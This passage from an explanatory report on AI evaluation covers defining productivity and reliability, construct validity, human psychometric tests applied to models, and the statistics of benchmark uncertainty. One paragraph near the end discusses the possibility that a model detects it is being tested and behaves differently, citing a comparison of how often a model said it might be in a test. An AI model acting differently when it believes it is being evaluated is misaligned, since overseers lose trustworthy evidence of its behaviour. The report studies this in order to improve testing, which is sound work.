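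"Defects after 90 days" could still mean defects per change or defects per week, and the two measures rank the assistants differently. B leads to fewer defects per 100 changes than A (5 against 6). But programmers with B make more changes, so they produce 0.60 defects each per week (12 × 0.05), against 0.48 with A (8 × 0.06) and 0.28 with no assistant. Someone who has to answer the phone when the software breaks will care about defects per week, where A does better than B.

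The company could use more than one definition if it decides beforehand how to combine them. Suppose it will buy an assistant that cuts the time per task by at least 10% and adds no more than one defect per 100 changes. Assistant A cuts the time by 25% but adds two defects, so it fails. Assistant B cuts the time by 12.5% and adds one, so it passes. If the company would accept two extra defects, both pass, and A is faster. The purchase therefore depends on the limit for extra defects, which testing can't determine. If the managers wait for the results before setting that limit, anyone who already prefers A can argue for a limit of two.

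Such thresholds are often missing. Only about 27% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. NAAIMES suggests two ways of setting a threshold when no standard exists. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, such as deleting a customer's data. Or they can compare the system with something familiar, such as its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same work.

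### How 17 organizations chose their targets

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 deployers of generative AI applications, including banks, hospitals and an airport. Each deployer first named the risks that mattered most to it, and the pair then tested some of them.

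Inaccuracy, including incomplete and inconsistent answers, was the most common concern in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), applying to 15 of the 17 applications. Breaches of application-specific rules and unsafe content were concerns for nine applications each. Five deployers were concerned about unfair bias and three about security. Specific concerns also varied by application. A company whose chatbot serves public agencies in Malaysia wanted to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities, while Changi Airport measured how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

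One of the 17 applications was a coding assistant that the technology company NCS used to reorganize existing code. NCS prioritized the risk of poor or insecure code, and its tester checked the output against the company's security and coding standards. That is a sensible target, but the test doesn't establish whether the assistant saved anybody time. A buyer who heard only that the assistant had been independently tested might easily assume that it saved time.

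AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives three reasons why choosing the tests was harder than running them and computing the numbers. Published lists of AI risks are long and change quickly, and even experts struggled to tell which risks applied to a given application. Many of the applications did work that nobody had tried to automate before, so there were few precedents for what counted as a good or bad result. Most of the output was also free text, and judging whether a summary is good enough is much harder than checking whether a program has put a transaction in the right category.

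The pairs narrowed the risks in two ways. Some, including NCS and the bank Standard Chartered, began with a comprehensive list of risks and rated each one for their own application. Others, including Changi Airport, began by asking what mattered to the deployer and the people affected. Starting from a list is more reassuring for an organization that has to satisfy a regulator, while asking about people's concerns is often faster, but the organization may have to justify afterward what it left out.

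Testers who use standard metrics still need to define what they are measuring. They often score a chatbot for "faithfulness" to the documents it draws on, which can mean that the documents support everything in the answer or only that they don't contradict it. If an airport's documents list only a flight's gate and the chatbot adds that there is a café beside it, the answer is faithful only in the second sense. A standard score for summaries can also give every fact equal weight, although a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong may be useless even if it is otherwise complete.

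Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. They spent so much of that time deciding what to test and how that most ran only a few hundred test cases. That was probably worthwhile, since they would have learned less from ten thousand cases of the wrong test. The foundation's reports on the pilot are evidence of how organizations choose what to test, but not of whether they chose well, because the foundation deliberately did not ask for the test results.

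### Reliability, a target that accuracy misses

Most of the deployers wanted accuracy, which is also what most tests of AI agents report. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average success rate hides much of what a user needs to know. Suppose one agent always completes the same seven of ten tasks and always fails the other three, while a second has a 70% chance of completing each of the ten. Both are 70% accurate. A company could give the first agent the seven tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did.

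Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers treat reliability in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

*Consistency* is whether the agent does the same thing when someone repeats the task. One metric for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent above scores 1 and the second scores 0.16. Other metrics compare the steps the agent takes and the resources it uses.

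*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

*Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. An agent should succeed on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It should also be more confident on the tasks it completes than on those it fails, so that users know which results to check.

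*Safety*, in the narrow sense used here, depends on how often the agent breaks the rules of its task and how bad the consequences are. The score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But their safety score can hide one too. A severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4%. A company that could accept the second agent but not the first would need separate figures for frequency and severity, which the study also reports.

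The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Over those two years, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rate more closely. But on GAIA they were no better at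 telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

The results come from only two benchmarks, and each agent ran in only one software setup. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The results are still good evidence that an evaluator who wants to know about reliability has to test for it, since a rising accuracy score doesn't measure it.

The study also shows how much an agent's measured reliability depends on the definition used. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for consistency, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to keep reliability separate from ability. NIST's risk management framework uses an international standard that defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. By that definition, the same agent is completely unreliable.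 Both definitions are reasonable, and Rabanser and colleagues present theirs as a working definition.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to list reliability as a separate evaluation objective. How much reliability an organization needs depends on how it plans to use the system. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reviews its work, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

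### Who should have a say

A definition of productivity affects people who may never see the test. If the software company measures accepted changes per week, programmers who work on difficult problems will look worse than colleagues who fix spelling mistakes. If it measures time per task, maintenance staff will have to deal with the hidden faults. Holmes and colleagues would consult the people who make the decision, those who will use the findings or be affected by them, and those who could gain or lose from the choice of criteria. For the coding assistants, that means at least managers, programmers, reviewers and maintenance staff.

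Hollek and colleagues assign responsibilities more formally. Experts in the subject approve the description of the field, and someone who knows how the organization uses the system approves the range of acceptable behavior. This at least makes clear who is responsible for a bad definition. For formal audits, they want the organization running the evaluation to be separate from the one whose system it tests.

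Consultation takes a lot of time. If the software company invited ten people to two four-hour workshops, it would use 80 hours of their time, about as much as many of the Singapore pairs spent on their whole project. Experts would then have to help choose metrics, label data, check automated graders and interpret the results. The AI Verify Foundation found that organizations accept in theory that they need experts but underestimate how much work the experts will have to do.

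Evaluators can reduce this work. Holmes and colleagues suggest using a language model to go through policies and records before the interviews, although it won't find habits that nobody has written down. Hollek and colleagues want evaluators to reuse definitions. For example, evaluations in Senegal, Peru, Nigeria and India could share one ontology of vaccine education, with local facts added for each country.

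Wallach and colleagues respond to the complaint about time and money by noting that evaluators can use the four levels without consulting anyone. They recommend consultation mainly when a quality is closely tied to people's lives and the stakes are high, and consider it most useful when writing the definition and questioning the results. That seems sensible. A team choosing a tool for its own use can probably write an adequate definition in an afternoon, while a public agency that wants to screen job applicants should expect to spend weeks.

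Wide consultation also may not produce agreement. Managers may still want speed while maintenance staff want fewer defects. Someone with the authority to decide has to do so, and should record which objections they overruled.

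## Whether a score measures the quality it is named after

An organization that has agreed on a definition still needs a test whose score reflects it. Keller and colleagues put this problem first in the list of 21 open measurement questions they compiled for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The questions cover what tests measure, whether the results hold in other settings, how to interpret and report results and, in a few cases, how to measure AI systems in everyday use. In their example of poor construct validity, an evaluator measures how accurately a model answers math problems and then describes the result as mathematical reasoning.

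A model can get a math problem right by working it out or by recalling a similar one from its training data. Both answers get the same score, but a model that relies on recall will probably do worse on an unfamiliar problem. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty measuring anxiety and intelligence, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their methods.

### Kinds of evidence

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain its four types of validity:

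- **Content validity:** the items are a fair sample of the subject.
- **Predictive validity:** scores correlate with something that happens later, such as performance in a job.
- **Concurrent validity:** scores correlate with something that researchers measure at about the same time, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis.
- **Construct validity:** scores reflect a quality that no single outcome or set of tasks adequately defines.

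"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) illustrates construct validity with an imaginary test that has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

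That takes several more studies. In the example, scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense a person is (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The lack of correlation with the last two is evidence against the idea that the test measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the whole set of expected relationships between the construct, other constructs and things people can observe.

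Cronbach and Meehl argue that a measure can become better than the standard researchers first checked it against, so checking against the existing anxiety scale need not be circular, even though that scale might be wrong too. People first had reason to trust thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. The readings then turned out to be more consistent than touch and to fit a theory of heat, so we now trust thermometers more than touch.

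The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that all the other kinds of validity are parts of construct validity. Lissitz and Samuelsen objected in 2007 that this view undervalues tests that are simply useful. Salaudeen and colleagues mostly agree with them and consider each kind of validity evidence separately for GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers often cite GPQA scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. The table summarizes how well the original GPQA paper supports the broader claim that a high score shows general reasoning ability.

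| Kind of evidence | Question | Evidence for GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the subject? | Experts wrote the questions and outscore non-experts, but some topics may be missing |
| Structure | Does the test capture the parts that make up reasoning? | Unclear |
| Relation to similar measures | Do high scorers also do well on other tests of reasoning? | Nobody had compared them |
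| Relation to different measures | Does the score reflect something other than memory for facts? | Uncertain: non-experts could search the web, but under a time limit |
| Prediction | Do scores predict later performance in scientific fields? | None |
| Generalization | Would the result hold for other question formats? | None |
| Consequences | Does using the score lead to good decisions? | Employers might replace scientists with a system that is only good at multiple-choice questions |

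The gaps in the table matter much less if a developer claims only that a model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences. The main checks are then whether the questions cover those sciences and whether the result holds on new questions of the same type.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers supply such evidence. (Their review, *Measuring what Matters*, has the same title as the study of ethical measures by Rismani and colleagues.) They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

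The experts recorded how each article defined the quality it was testing, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what it claimed. Two reviewers did this independently for 46 randomly chosen articles. Their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages in the review are approximate.

About 22% of the articles never defined what they were measuring. Of the definitions in the rest, 47.8% were of disputed qualities, such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of all the articles therefore had a widely agreed definition. Of all the articles, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the others had little way of telling whether a small lead was due to chance.

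The review makes eight recommendations to benchmark developers:

1. Define the quality.
2. Measure that quality and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors that models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

Several of these address problems a developer could easily miss. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, such as a particular kind of computer file. Producing that format can be difficult in itself, so a model may be marked wrong even when its answer is right. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately or allowing retries. They also warn about reusing questions from math contests that ban calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand,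 so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

Error analysis is perhaps the most useful of the eight for construct validity. If a benchmark measures reasoning, most wrong answers should contain bad reasoning. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, in an example almost identical to CAISI's. GSM8K's developers described it as a way to probe informal reasoning and said that its difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logic. They didn't analyze the errors, so one can't tell from the score which of the two a model lacks. The review concludes that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math, but that its relation to logical reasoning needs more explanation.

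The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and it can only count what developers wrote down. A benchmark may be good even if its developers never defended it in print, but its users then have to work out for themselves what it measures.

### Tests written for people

Many benchmarks take their questions from exams for people. These exams rely on the usually unstated assumption that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

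*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally. It calls a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A keystone is a valid test for models if they interpret the concept in the same set of ways, right and wrong, as people do. If models can also misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, a model might answer every keystone question correctly and still not understand it.

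To find out whether this happens, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They also got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong when deciding whether something was an example. The reported failure rate for that task is 55%, on a scale where guessing counts as 100%.

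The experiment assumes that a person who can define a concept correctly understands it, and teachers may doubt that, since students can also recite definitions they can't use. The models are also old (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among them), and current ones would probably do much better. But the argument about exams doesn't depend on these failure rates. Anyone who concludes from a bar exam that a model could practice law still has to show that the exam is as good a test of models as it is of law graduates.

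The difficulty of exam questions may also differ between people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. The order of questions from easy to hard is often much the same for models as for people, but the similarity varies widely between subjects and tests.

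Personality and attitude questionnaires raise the same problem in a form that researchers can check statistically. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a standard equation for the answer to one item:

*X* = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the person's true level of the trait, λ is how strongly the item reflects it (the item's "loading"), α is a baseline and ε is noise. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If λ is large for people and near zero for language models, a model's answer gives almost no information about its level of the trait, even though a person's answer gives a lot.

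An average score can hide the fact that a model ignored what the test statements said. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every statement. For "I am talkative" it gets 4 points for extraversion. For "I am quiet", which is scored in reverse, it gets 2. Its average is 3, which looks like an ordinary human score. In one reference sample, human averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait.

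Studies have found failures of invariance between people and models, and also between different models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Their answers didn't group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people, even where the usual reliability statistic looked good. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as simulated people. When four models received only demographic descriptions of those people, 16 to 22 items had significantly different loadings in each of the six possible pairings. Even comparing two models' scores may therefore be unsafe.

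*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether questionnaires predict behavior. The team gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then a practical task related to each. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the team counted words associated with gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to white and Black users. For morality, the models advised people facing dilemmas.

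The questionnaires related to one another as psychological theory predicts, which alone might have suggested that they worked. But none of them matched what the models did in the practical tasks. On sexism and racism, models that gave more prejudiced answers tended to behave in a less prejudiced way. The answers also became much less consistent when the team reversed the order of the options.

Seventeen models is a small sample, and a count of stereotyped words is a rough measure of sexism. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures of a construct disagree, the correlation alone can't show whether one of the measures is flawed or the construct is. Still, a company that wants to know whether a model writes biased references would do better to examine the model's references than to ask for its opinion of women.

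Writing new questionnaires for models may not solve the problem. The 2026 study of 25 models used a questionnaire designed for language models and still found a gap between the models' self-reports and their behavior. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends first gathering evidence that the construct is meaningful for a system without a body or a life history. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, adds that someone who says a model simulates anxiety has to establish much more than someone who only uses the model to sort text.

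### Separating ability from size

Scores on different ability benchmarks correlate strongly. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted a new model's benchmark scores from a few known ones. For eight models released in early 2025, the typical error was between 6 and 12 points with one known score, and between 0.5 and 4 points with ten.

If scores in math, coding and general knowledge all rise together, testers can save money by running fewer benchmarks. But this also raises a problem for construct validity, because a math benchmark may be measuring something much less specific than math. Sühr and colleagues suggest that this could simply be the amount of computing power used in training. A new "intelligence" benchmark that correlates with older ones would then have the same flaw.

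Kearns (2026) tries to separate the two in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, used the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied puzzles such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The basic method is factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden qualities, or factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together.

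Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor. It accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it tended to be higher in larger models. Kearns then built the "structured capabilities model", which differs in two ways. It rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near the top, and it includes the size of each language model explicitly:

capability = *w* × log(size) + remainder

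rescaled score = loadings × capabilities + error specific to the task

Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and *w* is how strongly a capability depends on size. The error term matters because a task's wording or format can affect its score for reasons unrelated to ability.

Three main factors in the new model account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the next as reasoning steps and a feel for meaning, and the smallest, which appears mostly in the biggest language models, as keeping track of several steps. The version that included size did better than the version without it on two standard measures that reward good fit and penalize complexity.

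Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was only a stand-in for size. The results support this less clearly than the thesis suggests. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three main factors were almost the same as when size was included, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

Kearns also tested prediction by hiding each task in turn, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and predicting the top fifth of scores on the hidden task. The new method's average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a leading rival method and 3.56 for size alone. The new method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage over the rival was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). A single task, on sequences of events, accounted for about 70% of the gap.

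Many models on the leaderboard Kearns used are variations on a few originals, so there are also fewer independent data points than models. All the tasks were multiple-choice. The thesis is useful because it shows that researchers can quantify the structure of a benchmark, which almost nobody does when publishing one. It doesn't yet establish that any of the three factors is reasoning, or that the factors predict anything outside BIG-Bench Hard.

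### When prediction is enough

Some people who use tests may not need a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish constructs from criteria, and claims about the two need different evidence. Suppose a model has a high GPQA score, and a researcher wants to claim that it would also do well on a PhD qualifying exam, which is a criterion. The researcher can give both tests to many models and check whether GPQA scores predict exam scores, without deciding what scientific reasoning is. Scientific reasoning is a construct, so a researcher who claims that the model is good at it needs all the kinds of evidence in the GPQA table.

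Cronbach and Meehl accepted that an employer can hire people with a block-moving test without caring about blocks, as long as the score predicts something useful about the job. Similarly, suppose the software company with the two coding assistants has tried ten assistants over the past year and found that the ones with higher scores on a public benchmark saved more time. It could reasonably choose its next one by score, even if nobody can explain what the benchmark measures.

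This approach is weak when something changes. The vendor of the eleventh assistant might have trained it on tasks very similar to the benchmark, or the company might switch from fixing old code to designing new products. The company can't tell from the record of the first ten assistants whether the prediction still holds. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about counselors, who need a theory of what a test measures because they often have to forecast how someone will behave in a situation that no study has covered. If the company knew that the benchmark mainly reflects skill at finding faults in existing code, it would know not to rely on its scores for design work.

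Researchers disagree about how often predictions fail in this way. Moritz Hardt, whose view Sühr and colleagues discuss, argues that benchmarks often rank models in the same order across datasets and tasks. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, accuracy changed but the ranking of the models hardly did. Sühr and colleagues accept this, but reply that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, and that other studies have found no relationship between results on old and new tests, or even a reversed one. Companies rarely train on the same data, so a buyer can't count on a stable ranking.

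However, a construct helps only if somebody has tested it, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that AI research has no explicit nomological network. A company that relies on a vague idea such as "reasoning ability" may well predict worse than one that rechecks the correlation between scores and outcomes every few months. Prediction is probably enough for a buyer with one steady use and good records, but not for a government institute that wants to know whether a model could help with a kind of attack nobody has attempted, because there are no past cases to correlate with the score.

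### Whether tests before release predict behavior in use

CAISI also lists as an open question how well tests before release predict what a system does afterward. Evidence is lacking partly because few evaluators have studied people using AI. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of interaction between people and the system.

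A test of outputs alone can miss failures that depend on the user. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. The model would get full marks on a benchmark that only runs the code. If monitoring after release revealed the problem, developers could add a test of how readable the code is. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the immediate output a first-order effect and the longer-term results of using the system second-order effects. For example, a benchmark can measure whether a summary is accurate, but not whether staff gradually stop reading the original documents.

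Safety test scores can also misrepresent how much harm a model does in use, because evaluators deliberately choose difficult or provocative prompts. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in response to 5% of prompts designed to elicit it. If only one real conversation in 10,000 resembles those prompts, such conversations would produce dangerous advice about five times in every million conversations. A second model might fail on only 2% of the provocative prompts but also make occasional dangerous mistakes in ordinary conversations. It could then do more harm in use than the first model, despite its better test score.

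*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes simulating a release as realistically as possible and counting how often the model misbehaves. It finds that this can help developers forecast how often each known kind of misbehavior will occur. Tests made of difficult prompts are badly suited to such forecasts, but developers still need them to find rare and severe failures. A forecast of known problems also doesn't cover problems that nobody has thought to look for.

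Even a realistic test may mislead if the model detects that it is a test and behaves differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the word "evaluability" for how far pre-release results carry over to the released model. Beam's developers compared how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests where users tried to get around the model's safeguards. That is mildly reassuring, but a model could detect a test without mentioning it, and the two settings can differ in many other ways that affect behavior. Weidinger and colleagues recommend a more direct check, which is to compare pre-release results with what monitoring finds after release and correct the tests where they disagree.

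## Which quantity a score estimates and how uncertain it is

Suppose a bank tests a mortgage chatbot with 200 questions, and it answers 70% correctly. The bank's experts agree on which topics to cover and what counts as a correct answer, so construct validity isn't in doubt. The score could estimate how often the chatbot answers those 200 questions correctly, or how often it would answer customers' mortgage questions correctly in general. The second estimate is less certain, and readers can't tell which one is meant if the report gives only "70%".

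### Measuring a length and scoring a model

Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for this problem. JCGM, a joint committee of international scientific and standards organizations, defines the measurand in its *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) as the quantity that someone intends to measure. Metrological traceability is a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations that connects a result to a reference, such as the definition of the meter. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after measuring.

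A steel rod expands as it warms, so an engineer measuring its length has to specify a temperature, such as 20 °C, to define the measurand fully. If the workshop is at 23 °C, a one-meter rod will be about 0.035 mm longer than it would be at 20 °C, and the engineer has to correct for that. If nobody specified a temperature, even a perfect instrument would leave some doubt about the rod's length. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty.

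| | Length of a steel rod | Accuracy of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Length at 20 °C | Often incomplete: which version, which questions, how many attempts? |
| Unit | The meter | Percentage points, which depend on how hard the questions are |
| Reference | Gauges that trace back to the definition of the meter | An answer key for one test |
| Population | Not needed for a single rod | The questions that the test items represent, which few evaluators define |

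AI tests lack an agreed unit, a reference standard and a defined population of tasks. Two banks that each wrote their own test questions therefore can't compare a score of 70% with one of 75%, whereas workshops in Brazil and Japan can compare the lengths of their rods because both measurements trace back to the meter.

But a test can be useful without a physical unit. JCGM allows the reference to be a procedure instead of a unit, as with the Rockwell hardness of steel. If everyone used the same items, prompts and scoring rule, their scores would be comparable with one another, but not with scores from other tests.

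Stating the measurand takes little effort. A commentary, *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, points out that under JCGM's definition, analysts must think clearly about what they will measure and state it when they publish. The bank could define its measurand as "the share of customers' mortgage questions in January 2027 that version 4 of the chatbot answers correctly under our scoring guide, with its current documents and one attempt at each question."

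### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to those in the benchmark. The average score can estimate both, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of items would have given a different score.

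A developer can check whether an update has broken anything by rerunning the same items and comparing benchmark accuracy. The bank needs generalized accuracy because its customers will ask questions other than those 200.

To estimate generalized accuracy, evaluators have to assume something about where the items came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats them as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. If the bank draws its 200 questions at random from last year's customer records, the population is real and the assumption is sound. If staff write questions that seem typical, the same formula still produces a number, but the population is then something like "all the questions our staff might have written", and the calculation can't account for topics they never thought of.

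The same choice arises with graders. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), language models rated how appropriate second-language learners' wording was for a situation. With four prompts, three models and one run, a reliability coefficient (maximum 1) was 0.93 when the three models were taken to represent all capable raters. With the same data, it was 0.98 for the narrower claim about those three models alone.

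### Deriving the two standard errors

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. Suppose a test has *n* items, and the system attempts each one *k* times and succeeds on item *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. The score is the average of all *nk* results.

Start with the fixed benchmark. One attempt at item *i* scores 1 with probability *p*ᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). This is zero if the system always succeeds or always fails, and largest if it succeeds half the time. Averaging *k* independent attempts divides the variance by *k*, and averaging over *n* items divides the mean variance by *n*:

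variance for the fixed benchmark = mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ÷ *nk*

For the population, the selection of items adds a second source of chance. Even if the bank knew every *p*ᵢ exactly, their average would vary from one random set of *n* items to another, with variance Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n*. The two sources add up:

variance for the population = mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ÷ *nk* + Var(*p*ᵢ) ÷ *n*

The standard error is the square root of the variance. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives an equivalent formula and notes that more attempts shrink the first term toward zero but leave the second unchanged.

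Now suppose the chatbot attempts each of the bank's 200 questions five times. Its chance of success is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half.

1. The mean of *p*ᵢ is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70.
2. The mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17.
3. Every *p*ᵢ is 0.2 away from the mean, so Var(*p*ᵢ) is 0.2² = 0.04.
4. For the fixed benchmark, the variance is 0.17/1,000 = 0.00017 and the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.
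5. For the population, the variance is 0.00017 + 0.04/200 = 0.00037 and the standard error is about 1.9 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. It runs from 67.4% to 72.6% for the fixed benchmark and from 66.2% to 73.8% for the population. If the bank requires good evidence of at least 67% accuracy, the chatbot meets that requirement for the fixed benchmark but not for the population.

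A common shortcut is to treat all 1,000 results as independent answers to 1,000 questions. That gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 points, which is wrong for both measurands. The shortcut can be off by much more than this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and Choi (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. The shortcut's intervals were about twice as wide as the correct ones for those 99 problems and half as wide as the correct ones for new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

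Zhou and colleagues also calculated that, for the typical model, even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% compared with a single run, because most of the variance came from differences between problems. In the bank's example the limit would be 56%, because the chatbot answers half the questions so inconsistently. *L2-Bench* (2026), which ran each of 1,000 language-teaching tasks three times, is closer to the programming case, with differences between tasks making up 85% to 92% of the variance.

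The formulas also assume that items are independent. Suppose the bank's 200 questions come from 20 customer letters, ten per letter, and the questions about each letter are either all easy or all hard. The questions then amount to only 20 independent draws from the population, and the standard error rises from 1.9 to about 4.7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* finds that allowing for such clusters can more than triple a standard error. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a math benchmark where several questions were generated from each template. It gives each template its own baseline difficulty.

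A comparison of two systems estimates the difference in their accuracy, and this estimate can be more certain than either score. Suppose a second chatbot has a 0.95 chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 0.55 chance on a hard one, so it averages 75%. If both chatbots answer the same questions, the differences in difficulty cancel out and the standard error of the five-point lead is about 1.8 points, so the lead is clear. If each answers a separate random set, the standard error is about 2.7 points and the lead is doubtful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets out the general method for paired comparisons, in which both systems answer the same questions.

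None of these standard errors covers every possible error in a score. If the answer key has mistakes in four of the 200 questions, the score could be off by two points no matter how many times the bank repeats the test. JCGM's definition of uncertainty includes such systematic effects, but the usual error bars on AI scores don't.

### What NIST found with 22 models

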